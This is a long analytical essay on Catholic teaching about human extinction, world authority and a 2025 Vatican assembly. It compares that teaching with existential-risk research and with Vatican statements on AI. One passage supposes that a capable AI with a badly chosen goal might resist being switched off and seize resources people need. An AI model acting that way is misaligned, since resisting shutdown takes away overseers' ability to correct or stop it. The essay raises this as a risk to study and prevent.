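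The Church had warned long before 2025 that humanity might destroy itself. In *Gaudium et spes* the bishops wrote that, without firm agreements on peace, humanity might know no peace except "the dreadful peace of death". In *Spe salvi* Benedict quoted the philosopher Theodor Adorno's remark that progress has led from the sling to the atom bomb, and wrote that science can "destroy mankind and the world" unless forces outside it steer it. He also cited a 1794 essay in which Immanuel Kant imagined a "perverse" end of all things besides the natural one. Kant meant a moral collapse in which people turn against Christianity and fear and self-interest rule. Benedict thought that any attempt to build a perfect kingdom without God would end in such a collapse.

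### Does God's promise to Noah rule out human extinction?

After the Flood, God promises Noah that the waters will never again destroy all living things (Genesis 9:11–15). The promise covers only what God will do, and only floods, so it does not guarantee that humanity is safe. In the same speech, God says he will demand a reckoning for every human life that another human takes (9:5–6), so he evidently expects people to go on killing. Second Peter 3:6–7 recalls the Flood and then predicts destruction by fire, which would make no sense if the promise covered every kind of destruction.

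A better argument that humanity is safe from extinction comes from the Creed, which says that Christ will come to judge "the living and the dead". If some people will be alive when he comes, humanity cannot have died out before then.

Teilhard, whom Francis recommended to the assembly, reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955), he considered disasters that might end humanity early, including plagues and wars. He granted that they were possible in theory but dismissed them because he believed that evolution was certain to reach its goal and could do so only through humanity.

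Gordon Kaufman, an American Mennonite, distrusted this kind of assurance. In *Theology for a Nuclear Age* (1985), he described some Christians who would see a nuclear holocaust as God's will, and others who trusted that God would never allow one. He argued that both groups take responsibility away from the people who would fire the weapons, and concluded that Christians had to rethink the idea of an all-powerful God who directs history. A Catholic can't follow him that far, but Benedict's point about freedom leads to nearly the same practical advice, because if God leaves people free to do evil, nobody can count on history turning out well.

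Even a firm guarantee that humanity will survive would not make prevention unnecessary. In Acts 27, during a storm at sea, an angel tells Paul that everyone aboard his ship will survive. When the sailors try to slip away in the small boat, Paul tells the soldiers that they cannot be saved unless the sailors stay. The soldiers cut the boat loose, and everyone reaches land. Thomas Aquinas, the most influential Catholic theologian of the Middle Ages, taught that God's providence settles the causes of events as well as the events. If God has decided that humanity will survive, he may have decided that it will survive because people negotiated a treaty or stopped an epidemic.

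The guarantee would also cover very little. A few thousand survivors would be enough to fulfill the Creed, so it wouldn't rule out a war that killed seven billion people. Most of the dangers Francis listed threaten far less than extinction. Catholics have a duty to prevent them because each life at stake has value, and no belief about the end of history removes that duty, just as belief in heaven doesn't excuse murder.

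### World organisations and the people who distrust them

Francis argued that people should value "instruments with a global reach" because hope is communal and the crisis is planetary. He regretted the "progressive irrelevance of international bodies" and blamed governments that protect narrow national interests. He then repeated the call he had made in paragraph 172 of *Fratelli tutti* for "more effective world organizations", with the power to provide for the global common good, end hunger and poverty, and defend human rights.

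The message doesn't name any organisation or say what powers it should have, but the cited texts are more specific. In *Fratelli tutti* Francis wrote that finance and business now cross borders and so tend to prevail over national politics. He wanted international institutions that could impose sanctions, with officials appointed by agreement among national governments. In *Laudate Deum* he complained that states had carried out climate agreements poorly because nobody could monitor or penalise them, and he asked for commitments that would be "efficient, obligatory and readily monitored". He also wanted pressure "from below", as in the Ottawa Process, in which campaigning groups helped to bring about the 1997 treaty against landmines when the United Nations could not. Tornielli (2023), in *“Multilateralism from below” to combat climate change and more*, an editorial for the Vatican's news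 service, gives equal weight to enforcement and to participation by everyone.

Many Catholics dislike all of this. Booth observes in the Catholic Herald that whenever a Vatican document mentions global governance, it sets off a lot of debate, especially among people who fear a world superstate. The fear is reasonable, because a body strong enough to make states cut their emissions might also press them to accept things the Church opposes, such as abortion. Rich countries might take control of it, and people who suffer under a bad world government would have nowhere to emigrate.

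Booth, an economist, answers that government exists to promote the common good. He argues that humanity is one and so has a global common good, and that it would be odd if the institutions for promoting it stopped at arbitrary national borders. Pucheta reads Francis as asking for Catholic universalism, which he distinguishes from "globalism", a uniformity that claims a worldwide consensus and overrides the convictions and traditions of nations.

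Francis's call followed earlier Catholic teaching. In 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis, John XXIII argued in *Pacem in terris* that some problems need a public authority with worldwide reach, which nations should set up by agreement and not by force. The Second Vatican Council repeated the idea two years later. In *Caritas in veritate* (2009), Benedict XVI asked for a true world political authority but warned of "a dangerous universal power of a tyrannical nature". His safeguard was subsidiarity, the principle that a higher body should leave to lower ones whatever they can do for themselves. Francis likewise wrote in *Laudate Deum* that multilateralism must not mean a world authority in the hands of one person or an elite, and in *Fratelli tutti* that clear legal limits should stop a few countries from taking control or imposing their culture on weaker ones.

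This history shows that Francis was not departing from tradition, but it does less to answer the worry that a world body could become tyrannical. Subsidiarity helps to decide which tasks such a body should take on, since no country can stabilise the climate alone and most can run their own schools. But it doesn't settle who would restrain a world body that ignored the principle. Francis recognised this gap in *Laudate Deum*, where he asked for new procedures for making decisions, settling disputes and supervising the results, though he left others to design them.

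### Leo XIV on the polycrisis and world authority

On 17 May 2025, nine days after his election, Leo XIV cited Francis's message to the Academy in a speech to the Centesimus Annus Pro Pontifice Foundation, a Vatican body that promotes Catholic social teaching. He said that Francis had spoken of a "polycrisis". In the official text (Holy See, 2025), he kept war, climate change, migration and technology from Francis's list of crises and dropped energy and epidemics. He added inequality, the stigma attached to poverty, job insecurity and weak labour rights, none of which Francis had named in the message. These additions suit a pope who took his name from Leo XIII, the author of the Church's first great encyclical on labour. In the same speech, Leo XIV recalled Leo XIII's efforts to bring capital and labour into dialogue.

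Leo XIV has stayed close to his predecessors on world authority. In *Message of the Holy Father on the occasion of the Plenary Session* (2026), dated 1 April and released on 14 April, he wrote to the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences that earlier popes had seen the need for updated institutions and "a universal authority", and he made subsidiarity a condition. He warned that a concentration of technological, economic and military power "in a few hands" threatens both democracy and peace among nations. On the last things, he wrote that charity can make the earthly city an imperfect "anticipation" of the City of God.

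Leo XIV differs from Francis more over why cooperation is failing. Francis blamed short-sighted national interests. In *Audience with members of the "Centesimus Annus Pro Pontifice" Foundation*, Leo XIV (2026) said on 30 May that "an anthropological crisis" lies behind the weakening of multilateralism, and that it comes from having largely forgotten the Creator. If he is right, better treaties won't address the underlying cause. But governments that don't share his faith also have to sign those treaties, and Francis's explanation is more useful to them.

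## How did the assembly treat technology, artificial intelligence and human extinction?

Artificial intelligence (AI) does not appear in any talk title in the Pontifical Academy for Life's January programme, in Francis's message, or in the statements that the Holy See Press Office published from the opening press conference. It may still have come up at the assembly. Lewis lists AI among the Academy's themes, though he doesn't connect it with any speaker. Spazio Spadoni links to the abstracts and session videos, which could show whether anyone discussed it.

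Technology in general got a little more attention. Francis counted "technological innovation" among his six converging crises, and genome editing, Jasanoff's subject, was the only technology named in a talk title. The remarks about technology at the press conference were mostly favorable. Tonelli said that people need science to produce the tools necessary for human survival. Radio Veritas Asia reported that he also said technology had radically improved people's lives since their grandparents' day. Paglia said that Noah used every available means to look for dry land, and joked that there were no drones back then.

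### Did Francis say that technology will not save us?

In the English text from the Holy See, Francis tells the academicians that "it will not be technology that saves us". That would have been odd to tell an audience that included Karikó, whose mRNA research made some COVID-19 vaccines possible. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimated that the vaccines prevented more than 14 million deaths in their first twelve months.

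But the English is a poor translation of the Italian original, *Messaggio del Santo Padre Francesco ai partecipanti all'Assemblea Generale* (Francis, 2025), which uses the word *tecnocrazia*, "technocracy". Francis also referred his readers to paragraph 101 of *Laudato si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment. There he begins to look for the human causes of the ecological crisis and proposes to focus on "the dominant technocratic paradigm", his name for the habit of treating every problem as one of technical control and efficiency. In the next paragraph he says it is right to rejoice in the advances of the past two centuries, including modern medicine.

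In paragraph 111, Francis objects that looking for a separate technical remedy for each problem hides the connections between them. Suppose a river keeps flooding a town. Someone thinking within the technocratic paradigm asks how high to build a wall, which the town may well need, but doesn't ask who cut down the forest upstream or why the poorest families live on the flood plain. The objection is especially relevant to a polycrisis, where the remedy for one crisis can worsen another. Growing crops for fuel, for example, may reduce oil use but raise food prices.

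Francis then moved straight from technocracy to deregulation, writing that a "utilitarian" and "neoliberal" loosening of rules across the world imposes the law of the strongest. The connection isn't obvious, because technocracy usually means rule by experts, who tend to write regulations. Paragraph 109 of *Laudato si'* helps explain it. Francis complains there that the economy accepts every new technology for profit, without concern for the harm it may do to people. If governments remove their rules, the people who own the technology can judge it mainly by profit and efficiency.

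This explains why Francis disliked deregulation, but regulation alone wouldn't change the habit of mind he described, because governments can also impose the law of the strongest. China's one-child policy was an extreme form of regulation, and it drew on population projections by a missile scientist, Song Jian.

### Paglia on human self-destruction

Paglia told reporters that humanity can destroy itself through climate change or nuclear weapons, and added that "we are really in a crisis about how to live together", according to Radio Veritas Asia. Lewis quotes him contrasting "the survival of the planet and humanity" with "their extinction", and reports that he named environmental collapse, technological recklessness and economic inequality as ways humanity could destroy itself.

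None of these dangers would destroy the planet, but they differ a lot in how many people they could kill. *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (Xia et al., 2022) estimates that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after soot blocked the sunlight. Even that would leave more than two billion alive. Climate change could kill and displace many people, but few researchers expect it to kill everyone. Inequality makes societies crueller and less stable but doesn't directly threaten the species.

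A government would need these distinctions to decide which danger to prevent first, but Paglia could argue without them that people should learn to live together, since that would help with every danger he named. Ten Have spoke of the "possible extinction of humankind" when he described the origins of bioethics, but he doesn't identify what might cause it in his published text.

### How does this compare with existential-risk research?

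Researchers who study existential risk start by separating extinction from lesser disasters. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. His reason was that only the second war would prevent all future generations. Nick Bostrom later broadened the idea of existential risk to include disasters that leave survivors but permanently ruin humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow.

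In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave rough odds that various dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. The assembly's public record covers some of these dangers much more than others.

| Danger | Ord's estimate | Place in the assembly's public record |
|---|---|---|
| AI that doesn't share human aims | 1 in 10 | Lewis's list of themes only |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Epidemics in Francis's list, with no mention of engineered ones |
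| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Paglia's remark; war in Francis's list |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Francis's list; Paglia's remark; a talk on the Anthropocene |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | None |

If Ord's estimates are even roughly right, the assembly nearly ignored the two greatest dangers in the table. But they are personal judgements, because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, held before the release of ChatGPT, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting shorter-term events, gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and about 0.4%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

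Even uncertain estimates can help set priorities. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, so a small risk of extinction can justify a lot of spending even if we give no weight to future generations. Estimates also draw attention to neglected dangers, such as laboratory-made viruses.

This method can miss harm that falls short of total disaster. A famine that kills a million people hardly changes the odds of extinction, so a ranking by those odds would put it near the bottom. The ranking also leaves out who caused a danger and who ought to pay for preventing it, which are the questions Paglia and Francis began with. In Catholic teaching, farmers whose crops have failed have a claim on other people's help because of their human dignity, even if humanity as a whole is not at risk.

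The idea of polycrisis also draws attention to how dangers interact, which readers can miss in a list of separate odds. Ord accounted for this with "risk factors", conditions that make existential catastrophes more likely without necessarily causing one. His main example is war between great powers, because frightened governments may build dangerous weapons or neglect safety to stay ahead. He thought it could add more than a percentage point to the total risk over the century, much more than his direct estimate for nuclear war.

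A researcher could combine the two approaches by first asking which dangers might end humanity, and then which of Francis's six crises are risk factors that make those dangers more likely. Without something like this, his list doesn't help someone with a limited budget set priorities. It includes both epidemics and migration, although an engineered virus could conceivably kill almost everyone and migration could not.

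Bioethicists can do this kind of work. The *Book of Abstracts* (2024) for a bioethics conference held the year before the assembly lists Vardit Ravitsky on whether bioethics can address existential threats, and Anders Sandberg on existential risks and the virtues of civilisations. It also lists Nicholas Agar's "The Big Problem with Charismatic Extinction Threats". Judging by the title, Agar may have worried that dramatic dangers attract more attention than they deserve, which would be a useful challenge to both Ord and Paglia. Roger Crisp asked whether human extinction might be good. The Academy, which was founded to defend human life, would probably answer no.

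### What had the Vatican already said about AI?

The Academy had been working on AI since at least February 2020, when it launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics and signed it with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian minister. The signatories committed to six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The principles suit problems such as a program unfairly refusing someone a loan. They are voluntary, so a company that breaks them faces embarrassment at most, and they include no plan for a system that its makers can't control.

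Three weeks before the assembly, Paglia attended an international summit on AI in Paris. Allaire (2025) interviewed him there for the Vatican's news service about the Academy's interest in AI and its collaboration with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Paglia wanted more people to know about a new frontier "that can transform even the human", as Periódico Avenida (2025) reported in Spanish, and he asked Europe to draw on its humanist tradition to put the person back at the centre. He was already worried about AI's effect on humanity, but he feared that it would change what people are rather than kill them.

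The Vatican had discussed the second worry only weeks earlier in *Antiqua et nova*, a long note on AI and human intelligence that its departments for doctrine and for culture published on 28 January 2025. Much of the note explains how the two kinds of intelligence differ and how people can use AI without harming human dignity. In the part on war, a paragraph on existential risk discusses weapons that choose their own targets, then machines capable of large-scale destruction, and reports that some AI researchers fear for the survival of whole regions or of humanity. The two departments thought this danger deserved serious attention, but in the next paragraph they called such risks theoretical and said the more pressing concern was malicious people misusing AI.

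This statement about AI and extinction was clearer than anything in the assembly's published texts, but it covered only one way AI might end humanity. Many researchers worry about systems that nobody built as weapons, a danger that a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't prevent. A very capable system with a badly chosen goal might resist being switched off, because it couldn't reach the goal once off, and it might take resources that people need.

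The Pontifical Academy of Sciences had linked AI to the Anthropocene, one of the assembly's subjects. In its programme for a 2024 plenary meeting, the academy proposed to examine AI and other innovations as "accelerators in the making of the Anthropocene", and to ask whether AI might help people make it sustainable (Pontifical Academy of Sciences, 2024). Max Tegmark, a physicist who has campaigned for a pause in building the most powerful AI systems, has also spoken at that academy.

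Given all this activity, the organisers of the March assembly may have left AI to other meetings. That choice still weakened a conference about crises that worsen one another, since AI could affect most of the other crises on Francis's list, for instance by making it easier to design a virus or by speeding up decisions in war.

### The 2025 congress on AI and medicine

The Academy held a separate congress on AI in the same building eight months later, "Artificial Intelligence and Medicine: the challenge of human dignity", from 10 to 12 November 2025. Leo XIV sent his good wishes in *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV to participants* (2025). The announcement, reproduced in Medische Ethiek's *AI and Medicine* (2025), describes both "tremendous opportunities" to improve health care and the danger of dehumanising the relationship between doctor and patient. For example, a program may read a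 scan more accurately than a doctor, but a frightened patient still needs someone to explain the result and stay to answer questions.

This was much closer to the Academy's traditional work than a conference on the end of the world, and it concerned the care of individual patients rather than human survival. Pegoraro has also kept up the older commitments. At a conference the Academy organised with the consulting firm Deloitte on 25 May 2026, he said the current debate gave the Rome Call "very strong confirmation", according to the Rome Call's *Archbishop Pegoraro* (2026).

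### *Magnifica Humanitas* on catastrophe and control

On the same day, the Vatican presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, dated 15 May, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's encyclical on labour. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, introduced it. In *Discorso di apertura*, Parolin (2026) described AI as an epochal turning point on which the question of humanity's future now centres. Leo XIV wrote in the encyclical that people should not treat AI as just another theme to study or "a crisis to be managed", because it challenges the categories of Catholic social teaching from within. In March 2025, Francis had listed technology as one of six crises.

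Leo never uses the words "extinction" or "existential risk" in the encyclical. He cites *Antiqua et nova* twice on AI weapons, but not its paragraph on existential risk. He comes closest when he discusses nuclear weapons. He recalls that fear of weapons "capable of destroying all of humanity" once led governments to negotiate, and regrets that they have abandoned this approach. He also warns that when nobody can tell who carried out a cyberattack, the victim may retaliate against the wrong country or too strongly. He says that in war nobody may entrust machines with "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions", which would clearly rule out letting a computer launch a nuclear missile.

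Leo worries most that people will survive but come to treat one another as things to optimise. He criticises thinkers who imagine "second-class" human beings serving an elite, and he insists that nobody should replace or surpass humanity. His concern overlaps with Bostrom's wider definition of existential risk, because a permanent order of that kind would ruin humanity's future even if nobody died, but Leo objects to such an order whether or not it is permanent.

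Leo's discussion of loss of control starts from the same facts that many safety researchers start from. He writes that developers "cultivate" AI systems more than they build them, and that even the designers have a limited understanding of how they work. He asks for more scientific research as well as moral judgement, but he doesn't consider what people should do if a system pursues aims that nobody gave it. He also asks whose values will guide "alignment", the effort to make AI act on human values. In his view, making AI more moral won't be enough if a small group decides what counts as moral.

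Even a fair parliamentary vote on a powerful AI system's values would achieve nothing if the system didn't follow them, so engineers first have to find a way to make sure it does. Leo is right, though, that solving only the engineering problem could also be dangerous, since a perfectly obedient system would give enormous power to whoever commanded it. Letting politicians slow AI down, as he asks, would help with both problems by giving researchers time to understand these systems and citizens time to argue about them.

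Leo's best-known phrase in this part of the encyclical is his call to "disarm" AI. Besides removing AI from weapons, he wants to free it from the race among companies and countries to build more powerful algorithms and collect more data, and to discredit the idea that technical power gives anyone a right to govern. He also wants to break up monopolies over AI and open it to public debate. The race he describes is a real danger because competitors have reasons to neglect safety. But each also has a reason not to slow down alone, so a disarmament agreement would need a way to verify compliance. Leo calls for independent oversight and, for weapons, an international framework, but he doesn't describe how inspectors would check a data centre.

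### Did Leo draw on the assembly?

Leo doesn't mention the assembly or use the word "polycrisis" in the encyclical, although he had quoted the term from Francis's message a year earlier. The encyclical and the assembly do share several concerns. Leo devotes a section to the technocratic paradigm and, like ten Have and Francis, criticises a resignation that passes for realism. These parallels are weak evidence that the assembly influenced him, since he refers repeatedly to *Laudato si'* and *Fratelli tutti*, which Francis also cited to the Academy.

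He uses different biblical images, Babel and Nehemiah, and mentions Noah only to situate the story of Babel. In that story, people build a tower to make a name for themselves and end up unable to understand one another. He contrasts this with Nehemiah, who returns to the ruins of Jerusalem, inspects the damage and gives each family a section of the wall to rebuild. Nehemiah is a better model than Noah for preventing disasters, because the people can still change what happens to their city and each of them has a specific job.

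Like Francis, Leo asks for more effective international institutions. He supports the United Nations but writes that its present weaknesses show that it needs profound reforms. He also observes that the norms and institutions needed to govern AI often develop more slowly than the technology.
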